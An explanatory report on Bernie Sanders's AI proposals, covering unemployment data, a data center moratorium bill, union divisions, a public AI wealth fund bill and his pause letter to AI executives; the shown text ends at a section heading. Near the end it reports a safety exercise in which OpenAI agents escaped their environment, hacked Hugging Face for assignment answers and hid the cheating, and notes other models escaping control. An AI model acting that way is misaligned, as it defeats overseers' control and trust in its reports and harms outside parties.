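In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, which suggests that AI is creating jobs too. Three percent of the workforce would be some 5 million people, but only about 38 respondents said they had lost a job to AI, so the true share could easily be 2 or 4 percent. The survey also misses people who failed to get hired, and the better studies suggest that most of the harm falls on them.

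### What mass unemployment would look like

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1 percent in October 2026 to 4.0 percent in November, but only because people left the labor force, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less.

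Hinton hasn't said what rate would count as "massive unemployment". A fair minimum would be 10 percent for at least two years while the economy grows. The US has reached 10 percent several times since the Great Depression, but only during or soon after recessions, and never for as long as two years. The table shows how many people would be unemployed if earlier peak rates applied to today's labor force of about 172 million.

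| Unemployment rate | When the US had it | People unemployed today at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | November 2026 | 6.9 million |
| 10.0% | October 2009 | 17 million |
| 14.8% | April 2020 | 26 million |
| About 25% | 1933 | 43 million |

Reaching 10 percent unemployment would therefore take about 10 million more unemployed people. Even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and each meant one more unemployed person, the rate would be about 4.9 percent.

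The official unemployment rate can understate the damage, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey notes that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, thinks employers are running out of people to hire, but a shortage should push up wages, and real pay is falling. Some of the million may have given up on finding a job, while others retired or left the country. Counting all 1 million as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6 percent.

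The share of adults who have a job is a better indicator for Hinton's forecast, because it falls whether displaced workers look for work, give up or retire early. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts it at 59.3 percent in November. The share also falls as the population ages, so the figure for people aged 25 to 54 is more useful still. If AI were causing mass unemployment, that figure would drop by several percentage points and stay down while companies' output kept rising.

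## The bill to halt data center construction and the unions' response

Sanders wants Congress to act before job losses reach the scale he and Hinton predict. His main proposal is a moratorium on building new AI data centers until Congress passes certain safeguards. The proposal has divided the unions that usually support him, because some of their members build data centers and others fear that AI will take their jobs.

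### From a television interview to a bill

Sanders said it was time to think seriously about a moratorium on data center construction on 28 December 2025, in a CNN program that also included an interview with Hinton. He added that communities near data centers were already paying more for energy, according to eWeek's *Bernie Sanders Sounds Alarm on AI, Calls Out Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos* (2025). Two months later, Denver's mayor announced a citywide moratorium. Sanders responded with a statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, in which he recalled that people had at first thought his proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite".

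Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 25 March 2026, without cosponsors. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 House sponsors, all Democrats. In March, the Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Neither version had left committee by the end of August. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them.

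They have gained one useful ally in Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the main House committee considering the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that he came out for a national moratorium in the week Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill. He would be in line to chair the committee if Democrats won a majority. But President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and his administration wants data centers built faster.

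### What the bill would halt

The halt would apply to any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* does not define. It would also apply to any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if the site has liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. AI chips use a lot of power in a small space, so these features help distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones.

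The bill would block new data center construction and stop projects already under way. *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026), by the electricians' union IBEW, reports more than 1,600 data centers under construction in the US, though not all of them would meet the bill's definition. Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners couldn't upgrade them. The bill doesn't define an upgrade. If replacing old chips with new ones counts, the country's AI computing power would hardly grow. Otherwise, companies could keep adding computing power in their existing buildings.

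The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensure the following and expressly end the moratorium:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, including through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that spread the companies' wealth among the public.
- New data centers don't raise anyone's electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities approve.

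Taken literally, the condition about displacement is nearly impossible to meet, since almost any useful technology displaces somebody. But it would matter less in practice, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could end the moratorium with any law it liked, however weak the safeguards.

Hinton does not appear to have taken a public position on data centers. The bill cites him twice, once for his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity and once for supporting a ban on superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his Senate speech of 25 February, Sanders said that Hinton and other experts had told him people could lose control of AI. None of these statements is about construction, and someone could share Hinton's fears and still think a building ban is a poor way to address them.

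### Whether a halt would protect workers

Sanders told the Senate that a moratorium would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". AI companies need computing power to train better models and to run them for customers. If they couldn't build data centers, models would probably improve more slowly, employers would probably replace fewer workers each year, and Congress would have more time to decide how to share the gains. The companies would also have a reason to accept safeguards, because they couldn't build again until Congress passed a law.

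Economic theory partly supports this argument, since companies have more reason to employ people while computing power is scarce, and a moratorium would prolong the scarcity. But it would also raise the price of computing, to the benefit of companies that already own data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would lose the chance to expand, but they would also be protected from new competitors, which Sanders does not want.

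The halt might also come too late for many workers. The US already has more than 4,000 data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Software improvements also let the same chips do more work. At $40,000 a job, Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue in July 2026 corresponded to at most 2.5 million jobs. If better software tripled the chips' output, that ceiling would rise to 7.5 million without any new data centers. AI needs very little computing to answer a customer's call, so a halt would probably do little to protect call center workers. It would do more to delay AI that needs a lot of computing per task, such as agents that work on a problem for days.

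Companies could also try to build abroad. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future*, argues that a halt would give foreign competitors a strategic advantage. Sanders anticipated this, and his bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable safeguards. A country would need both government approval of AI products and policies to prevent job displacement. Probably no country has both, so the ban would at first cover American allies as well as China.

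The export ban makes the bill more coherent, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. It would also make the bill more expensive, since those companies would lose most of their foreign customers as well as sales to new data centers at home. The ban's effectiveness would depend on whether the US could control chips that factories in Taiwan make and ship directly to other countries. China could continue with its own chips. The bill also would not stop American employers from replacing staff with AI run in foreign data centers.

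A halt of a year or two would probably slow job displacement somewhat but not prevent it. How much it helped workers would depend on what Congress did in that time. Sanders says Congress is far behind in understanding AI, and members who now reject a moratorium would have to agree on much more complicated laws to lift it properly.

### What electricity bills add to the case

Much of the public support for stopping data centers has little to do with jobs. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July. An August poll by Heatmap Pro put it at 75 percent. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums by March. In July, New York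 became the first state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted permits for very large data centers until the state writes rules for them (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*).

Data centers can raise household bills even though they pay for the electricity they use. Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $500 million on power lines and a power plant to serve a new data center. If it recovers the money from all its customers over 20 years, each household pays about $25 a year, before interest. If the data center closes after five years, households may have to keep paying for equipment that nobody needs.

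In North Carolina, Duke Energy expects data centers and other large users to account for more than 80 percent of its new demand, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. It is less clear how much data centers have already added to bills. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, notes in *Resolution 7* (2026) that electricity bills in many states are rising faster than wages, but that the increases have many causes.

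Many politicians in both parties now say they want data centers to pay for the equipment they need. In September, a Senate Democrat blocked a House-passed bill on the subject because it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating a large energy bill that would make data centers cover the cost of their power and grid improvements. Sanders voted no. Greenwood points out that senators who voted no didn't necessarily oppose the data center provision. Jeff Merkley of Oregon, for example, supported it but thought other parts of the bill would encourage fossil fuels.

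Energy costs therefore help Sanders politically more than they support his argument. They give people a reason to oppose a nearby data center, but that reason would disappear if the owner paid the full cost of the center's power, and AI would still displace just as many workers.

### The union leaders who joined Sanders

On 16 April 2026, leaders of several large unions joined Sanders at the Capitol to warn about AI. He opened the event by calling for a moratorium, according to the teachers' union AFT.

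Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, compared AI with NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. He said politicians had promised that NAFTA would create millions of jobs and that anyone who lost out would get retraining, but that it destroyed millions of jobs instead (Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*). Most economists think NAFTA cost far fewer jobs than that. Fain has a better case that politicians broke their promises to help workers. The AFL-CIO wants Congress to reauthorize the federal program for workers who lose jobs to trade, and says nearly 200,000 of them have gone without its help because of politics.

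Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, said robots can't replace human teachers, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, asked why unions should have to win protections "contract by contract" when the problem was national. Her question is a good one because unions represent few of the workers at risk. Outside construction, only 5.9 percent of private sector workers belonged to a union in 2025.

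Bloomberg Law found that only two of the leaders, Jamie Brown of National Nurses United and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, explicitly backed a slowdown, although anyone watching could have concluded that all these unions supported the moratorium. Weingarten later said, "We did not call for the moratorium", and added that the AFT was deferring to the AFL-CIO.

### Why the construction unions object

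The unions whose members build data centers want the work to continue. In May, the IBEW urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on construction. The union estimates that electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a typical data center. The plumbers' union answered Pallone in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026), promising to keep fighting for the work. LIUNA (2026), the laborers' union, said in August that moratoriums "are not the answer".

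Data centers account for only 2.3 percent of US construction spending, but some union branches depend on them heavily. Data center work provides at least half of the working hours for the electricians' branch in the Washington area and at least 40 percent for the building trades in central Ohio, officials there told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2026). If the work stopped, some members could move to other projects, but others would be unemployed within weeks.

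The conflict is between construction jobs that exist now and other people's jobs that AI may take later. Under a moratorium, an electrician in Virginia would almost certainly lose work right away, while the benefit would go to accountants and call center workers, and might never come. Union electricians also could not stop AI by refusing the work themselves, because contractors already have plenty of nonunion labor to hire. An industry survey cited in Jacobin estimates that about a third of data center construction is union.

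Sanders's bill would require every data center built after the halt to create union jobs at prevailing wages. But the construction unions would have to give up their current work and wait for a divided Congress to pass several difficult laws. They already get some of what he promises through their own agreements with companies such as OpenAI. In October, Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the electricians and plumbers had formed an alliance with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums.

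| Union | Position on a national moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorses the bill |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorses the bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Supports a slowdown but has not formally endorsed the bill |
| American Federation of Teachers | Wants safeguards and has not called for a moratorium |
| National Education Association, United Auto Workers | Leaders joined Sanders in April but did not explicitly back a slowdown |
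| IBEW, plumbers, laborers | Oppose it |

The professors' endorsement, in a statement by the AAUP, is awkward for Weingarten, because that union is an affiliate of hers.

### Conditions instead of a halt

The AFL-CIO has to keep unions on all sides of the issue together. At its June convention in Minneapolis, it demanded that companies build and run data centers with union labor and pay their fair share of energy and water costs, but it didn't ask for a halt to construction. Nelson told Bloomberg Law that this position fell short. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, argued that companies can build data centers responsibly and that hospitals and universities need them (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

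Other compromises are similar. The building trades unions support a bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland that would set labor standards for data center construction, according to their umbrella organization, NABTU (2026). Minnesota and Washington have considered giving tax breaks only to data centers that pay construction workers prevailing wages, MultiState reports. In *Data Centers* (2026), delegates to the August convention of AFSCME, the public employees' union, proposed that its branches consider supporting state and local moratoriums to allow time to study the effects.

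These conditions could improve construction jobs and protect households from higher bills, but they would not help an office worker whose employer buys AI. To protect workers in that position, the AFL-CIO wants employers to bargain with unions over how they use the technology. The Teamsters want the law to require a human safety operator in every self-driving taxi and truck. This requirement would protect drivers more directly than a halt to construction, but Congress or the states would need a different rule for each occupation. The requirement would also keep people in jobs that machines may eventually do more safely.

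Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, offered another alternative while sharing a stage with Sanders at Stanford University on 20 February 2026. He shares Sanders's worries about billionaires but doesn't want a moratorium. According to a Guardian article republished by Sanders's office, he would rather "steer" AI and favors a "Singapore model" in which data centers keep growing but with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient water use. This is closer to Sanders's position than it sounds, because Singapore itself stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict efficiency standards.

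Better data centers would not slow displacement, so Khanna's plan for jobs relies on the seven principles for "Democratic AI" that he presented the same evening. They include using AI to extend what people can do instead of eliminating their jobs, giving workers a share of productivity gains, and making it easier for companies to hire people than AI agents (The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality*, 2026). Governments could pursue the last of these by cutting payroll taxes, for example, which would make workers cheaper to employ without stopping any construction. But if the price of AI labor keeps falling, the tax cut will have to grow for people to stay competitive.

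## The bill for public ownership of AI companies

A halt to data center construction would at best delay the loss of jobs. Sanders's other main proposal deals with who owns AI companies and who gets the profits. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that would give the public half of every large AI company. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns on behalf of its people. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Like the moratorium bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

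### Which companies would hand over shares

Two weeks before the text came out, Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders wanted every American to own a piece of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers many more companies than that. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from the following activities:

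- running AI data centers
- making chips, computers or networking equipment for them
- developing, distributing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations
- developing or making robots that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence

Nvidia would qualify, and so might a manufacturer of self-driving tractors.

AI companies with other businesses would have to split in two within 90 days, and the public would get half of the AI part. That deadline is unrealistic. AT&T had about two years to break itself up in the 1980s, and its local telephone companies were easier to separate than the AI inside Google's search engine. Read literally, the bill would also forbid companies in other lines of business from owning any part of an AI company, so Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI.

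### How the public would get its half

The companies would pay this tax in new shares instead of cash. A company with 1 billion shares would create another 1 billion and give them to the Treasury, so someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. The public would receive half of each class of shares, including any with extra votes. Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, would drop to about 25 percent.

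Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but smaller transfers would follow. Whenever a company issued more shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

### Who would control the shares

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three, and the president would choose from those lists with the Senate's consent. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but in 2026 Republican leaders would have written all of them and President Trump would have chosen from them. The majority leader would have to consult Sanders, as the labor committee's ranking member, about the seat for labor, but could ignore his advice.

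The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also use its shares to put as many directors as possible on each company's board, probably about half. These directors could pursue the same goals even at the expense of profit, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but couldn't push one through alone. Sanders seems to want mainly the power to block. In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said the public's representatives would tell billionaires who wanted to do something harmful, "sorry, you can't do that". But a board doesn't vote on most of what a company sells. It might vote on a merger or a new data center, but is much less likely to vote on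 a contract to answer an insurer's phone calls.

The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct. This is ordinary antitrust policy, but it makes the bill a poor answer to the competitive pressure that Hinton blames for companies replacing workers. An owner of half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic could relieve that pressure by restraining both companies together, but the bill appears to rule this out.

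### The argument from human knowledge

Sanders's case for public ownership is that the public helped make AI. In a Senate speech on 1 June, which Thomson Reuters reported, he argued that everyone should benefit from AI's profits because AI is based on knowledge that people developed together. He told NPR that every book, poem and work of mathematics becomes part of AI, and that the people whose knowledge and work built it deserve the benefits.

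This argument has some merit. Companies trained their models on enormous amounts of writing, mostly without paying for it, and the models would be useless without it. But every industry uses knowledge it didn't pay for. A drug company relies on two centuries of published chemistry, and few people conclude that the public should own half of it. Sanders could reply that AI companies copied particular people's work and now sell a substitute for them. That is a good reason to pay writers and programmers, but a weaker one to pay every American, since much of the writing came from abroad. It also hardly applies to companies that make chips or networking equipment.

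The argument is also not a reason for setting the public's share at 50 percent in particular. Sanders chose that number because he wanted control, as his meeting with Sam Altman made clear.

### The meeting with Altman

Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked to meet Sanders just after the senator announced the plan, and they talked privately for nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office in the first week of June. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman said he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies. He couldn't support a 50 percent stake but offered to work with Sanders to promote the general idea. Sanders's staff said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points, including a stake large enough to give the public a say in decisions. Sanders also objected to the AI industry's spending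 on elections. Altman called the conversation "great", while Sanders later told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the plan.

They were discussing different things. If the government owned 10 percent of OpenAI, it would profit from the company's growth without being able to stop anything, and it might become more reluctant to regulate the company. A chief executive could easily like that arrangement. President Trump was also interested in a public stake, and his administration had already acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Sanders told NPR that he doubted Trump would be an ally, because his own bill was about control.

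### What each person would receive

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year to start with. The calculation is:

*payment per person = s × V × r ÷ N*

*s* is the public's share of the companies, *V* is what the companies are worth, *r* is the part of the fund paid out each year, and *N* is the population, about 340 million.

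The public's half of Anthropic alone would be worth $1 trillion at the $2 trillion price that the press reported in October 2026. The bill sets *r* at 5 percent, which gives $50 billion a year, or $147 per person. The same calculation for the whole $7 trillion fund gives $350 billion a year, or $1,029 per person.

The fund would have difficulty finding the cash, because the bill forbids any payment that would require selling its shares. The money would have to come mainly from dividends. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was $974 million. If it earned that every quarter and paid all of it to shareholders, the public's half would come to less than $6 per person a year. To provide $147 per person, Anthropic would have to pay $100 billion in dividends, because half would go to private shareholders. Its third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a full year, was only $67 billion.

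Older companies such as Nvidia could pay more, but the covered companies together would need to pay $700 billion a year, which is more than the roughly $630 billion in dividends that the entire S&P 500 paid in 2024. The $1,000 payment is therefore not realistic at the start, unless the commission sells shares and gives up some of its votes.

Nobody would have a legal right to the payment either. The bill only authorizes Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing, so money spent on those services would not be available for payments. Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have invested nothing, but if share prices halved, the $1,029 would halve too.

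Even the full payment of $1,029 would replace less than 2 percent of the wage of a typical full-time US worker, who earns a little over $60,000 a year. If Congress gave the $350 billion only to people who had lost their jobs, it could replace $60,000 salaries for 5.8 million of them. Divided among the 97 million workers in the Senate staff's estimate, the money would come to about $3,600 each.

If AI companies became ten times as valuable by taking over work that people now do, the payment would rise to about $10,000 a year. That makes the fund a sensible form of insurance against income moving from workers to AI companies. But it would not cover every way of losing a job to AI. If competition kept AI cheap, the gains would go to consumers and to the employers who buy it, and the fund would own no shares in those employers.

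Sanders uses Alaska and Norway as precedents. The Alaska Permanent Fund is worth more than $89 billion, according to the bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The table compares the three funds, with approximate figures per resident.

| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI fund | $7 trillion | $21,000 | $1,029 at most |
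| Alaska | $89 billion | $120,000 | $1,000 in 2025 |
| Norway | About $2 trillion | $350,000 | None |

Alaska's fund has almost six times as much money per resident as the AI fund would, but it paid about the same amount. Its payments have also been unreliable, falling from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Norway sends out no checks and uses a small part of its fund each year to support the government's budget. It spreads its money over thousands of foreign companies and owns only a small share of each, so no single industry's collapse would ruin the fund. The AI fund would hold half of every company in a single industry, because it is meant to provide control as well as income.

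When NPR's interviewer asked how much $1,000 would help if AI permanently changed the economy, Sanders answered that public representation on the boards was "the more important point".

### Whether the Constitution allows it

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Taxes don't normally count as taking property in this sense, so a court would have to decide whether the bill really imposes a tax.

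The closest precedent may be *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government owed compensation. Requiring a company to hand over half of its shares looks rather similar.

Sanders's supporters could reply that the raisin program was not a tax, that Congress has broad power to tax, and that courts have allowed taxes on the privilege of doing business as a corporation since 1911. This is probably why the bill describes itself as an excise tax on AI "activity". This label may also help it avoid a rule that the federal government must divide direct taxes on property among the states by population. But once a company passes the $200 million threshold, the tax is half of its shares, however much AI activity it carries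 out. If the court followed the raisin case, the government would have to pay for the shares, and it couldn't afford the $7 trillion. An ordinary tax on profits would be much safer legally.

### Effects on investment

The free-market think tank American Action Forum argues that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. The bill's treatment of new shares partly supports this argument. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, the public fund owns half of it, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. The fund would get enough free shares to keep its half, so its stake would grow from $500 billion to $505 billion. The company's earlier private owners would lose that $5 billion. They would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, or not to expand.

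The $200 million threshold is another problem. A company with $199 million in AI revenue would keep all of its shares, while one with $201 million would have to give half of them to the public. A growing startup might turn customers away to stay below the threshold. Congress could fix this easily by phasing the tax in.

Norway shows that a government can take most of an industry's profits without driving it away. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent, but it also lets companies deduct what they invest, so the state in effect shares the cost of a failed well. Sanders's bill would give the public half the value of the AI companies without the public contributing to their spending. He chose to tax shares instead of profits, telling the Senate that the stock was "far more valuable".

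Slower investment wouldn't bother Sanders much, since he says the public must be able to slow AI down, but it would reduce the payments. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill contradicts its own purpose, because directors who vote against a company's financial interests would destroy the wealth the fund is supposed to share. That goes too far, because an owner can reasonably accept a lower return to avoid doing harm. Still, avoiding harm does conflict with sharing wealth. If AI companies earn much of their money by replacing workers, a commission that protects workers will have less to pay out.

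### A government that regulates and profits

A government that received $350 billion a year from AI companies would lose money whenever it restricted them. Members of Congress might hesitate to pass Sanders's own moratorium if it meant smaller checks for their voters. A president could also use the commission to reward friendly companies and punish others.

The government already has a milder version of this conflict, since it collects taxes from every industry it regulates. Under the bill's protections, commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or work for them for five years after leaving office, the president could remove commissioners only for serious failings, and the fund could not bail out a failing AI company. These rules would limit personal corruption, but voters would still come to depend on AI profits. Smaller stakes would reduce the temptation but also give the public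 less control.

### Basic income and the worth of work

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement. If Congress paid out the fund's money as equal checks, the checks would amount to a very small basic income.

Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that he had advised officials in the British prime minister's office that a basic income was a good idea. He expected AI to make society richer but feared that the money would go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs. He doesn't think cash is enough, though. He told the Financial Times in September 2025 that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity", because people get a sense of worth from their jobs.

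Sanders has put even more weight on work. In 2019, when Andrew Yang was running for president on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, Sanders said he would rather guarantee everyone a job, because most people want to be productive. His other labor proposals also assume that people will keep working:

- A shorter week. In 2024 Sanders introduced a bill to cut the standard week from 40 hours to 32 over four years, without a loss of pay. He told NPR that a shorter week with higher pay would be one of the good uses of AI.
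- The robot tax that he had already proposed by 2023.
- Workers on boards. In his 2020 presidential campaign he proposed that employees of large companies elect 45 percent of the directors and gradually receive 20 percent of the shares.

The shorter week would work well if AI took over part of everyone's job. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week, 4,000 hours in all, and AI takes over 800 of those hours. The remaining 3,200 hours could provide 80 full-time jobs, or 100 jobs of 32 hours. But if weekly pay stayed the same, each hour would cost the employer 25 percent more, giving the employer a reason to automate further. And if AI took over 3,600 hours, sharing the rest equally would leave each person with four hours a week.

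Seats for workers would have a similar weakness, because they would represent very few people at a company with hardly any employees. They also wouldn't help people who work elsewhere. OpenAI's employees have little in common with the call center workers its products may replace. The fund would represent the public, including people without jobs.

Public ownership therefore fits Hinton's forecast better than most of Sanders's earlier proposals do. If nearly all income went to whoever owned the computers, people would need to own a share of them or receive money from those who did. In 2023 Hinton also criticized private ownership of "the means of computation," though as a general principle and not as an endorsement of this bill. Neither the fund nor a basic income would restore the sense of worth that both men think people get from work.

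### The statement by Nobel laureates

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, also called for preparation in a short statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists its organizers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

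The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. It lists large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it complements people, but doesn't endorse a sovereign wealth fund, a basic income or any other specific policy.

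The vague wording helped attract signatures from people who disagree about nearly everything else, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right. It also makes the statement weak support for Hinton's forecast, because the signers agreed only that mass displacement could happen, while Hinton thinks it very likely.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied in effect that companies are already steering AI. He sees their pursuit of AI that can do everything people can as a plan to displace people from meaningful work. He wants companies to build a different kind of AI, whereas the payments from Sanders's fund would share the profits of whatever they build.

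The organizers' announcement and Axios name only a few of the signers. Hinton isn't among those named, but he may still have signed. Cunningham, one of the organizers, described the situation much as Hinton had at Georgetown: "We are driving in the fog".

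## The pause letter, the superintelligence ban and Hinton's briefing of senators

Sanders's bills on data centers and public ownership came out of his concern about jobs and inequality. During 2026 he gave increasing attention to another danger Hinton had described to him at Georgetown, that people could lose control of AI and it could wipe them out. By September he was proposing to ban superintelligence, and Hinton was briefing senators at his invitation. The two men agree about the danger, but Hinton wants companies to prove that their AI is safe before releasing it, while Sanders wants them to stop developing more advanced AI for now.

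### From jobs to human survival

Sanders cited Hinton on loss of control within weeks of the Georgetown event, first on CNN and then in his Senate speech of 25 February 2026. He opened that speech by calling AI the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026), and went on to discuss both jobs and survival. His data center bill a month later also covered both.

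The panel Sanders convened on 29 April was mainly about AI's risk to human survival. It was livestreamed from the Capitol and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke with Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Hinton did not take part, though the speakers backed his estimate of the risk.

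Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. His presence helped Sanders answer the common objection that China would overtake the US if American companies slowed down. It was evidence that a prominent Chinese adviser takes the danger seriously, though an adviser can't promise that his government will slow down too.

### The letter of 10 August

Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to pause AI development and "stop building machines that humans cannot control". He didn't mention jobs or say how long the pause should last, which models it should cover or what would end it. He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the three men did nothing.

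Sanders's main evidence was a July safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had escaped their control. These incidents are good evidence for Sanders's claim that companies can't fully control what they are building. His claim that the hack clearly violated federal law is more doubtful, because the main federal hacking law applies to people who break in intentionally.

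Sanders's other example was that AI had helped create new viruses, which he feared could lead to bioweapons. Researchers designed those viruses on purpose, so the example illustrates the danger of people misusing AI rather than of AI escaping control. The AI the researchers used would also remain available during a pause in development.

Sanders wrote that the companies' own top scientists agreed with him, which is only partly true. He was apparently referring to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Someone could support that without believing that AI already needs to be slowed down. Amodei, one of the three men Sanders was writing to, had also signed the statement.

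Sanders's best argument came from promises the companies had made. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk and they lacked adequate safeguards. He said AI had reached that level.

But the companies had left it to themselves to judge when that happens, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) points out. OpenAI came closest to meeting its own condition. The week before the letter, it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. But OpenAI had promised to halt development, not just delay a product. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so Sanders was quoting a promise the company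 no longer made.

Sanders also wrote to only three companies. He left out Google and Elon Musk's AI company, which would have gained customers if the other three had paused. "Pacing the Frontier" argued that no lab can slow down alone without losing too much ground to its competitors. Hinton similarly thinks that competition drives companies more than their owners' characters do. A law that covers every company can solve that problem, at least within one country, but a letter can't.

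### How the companies responded

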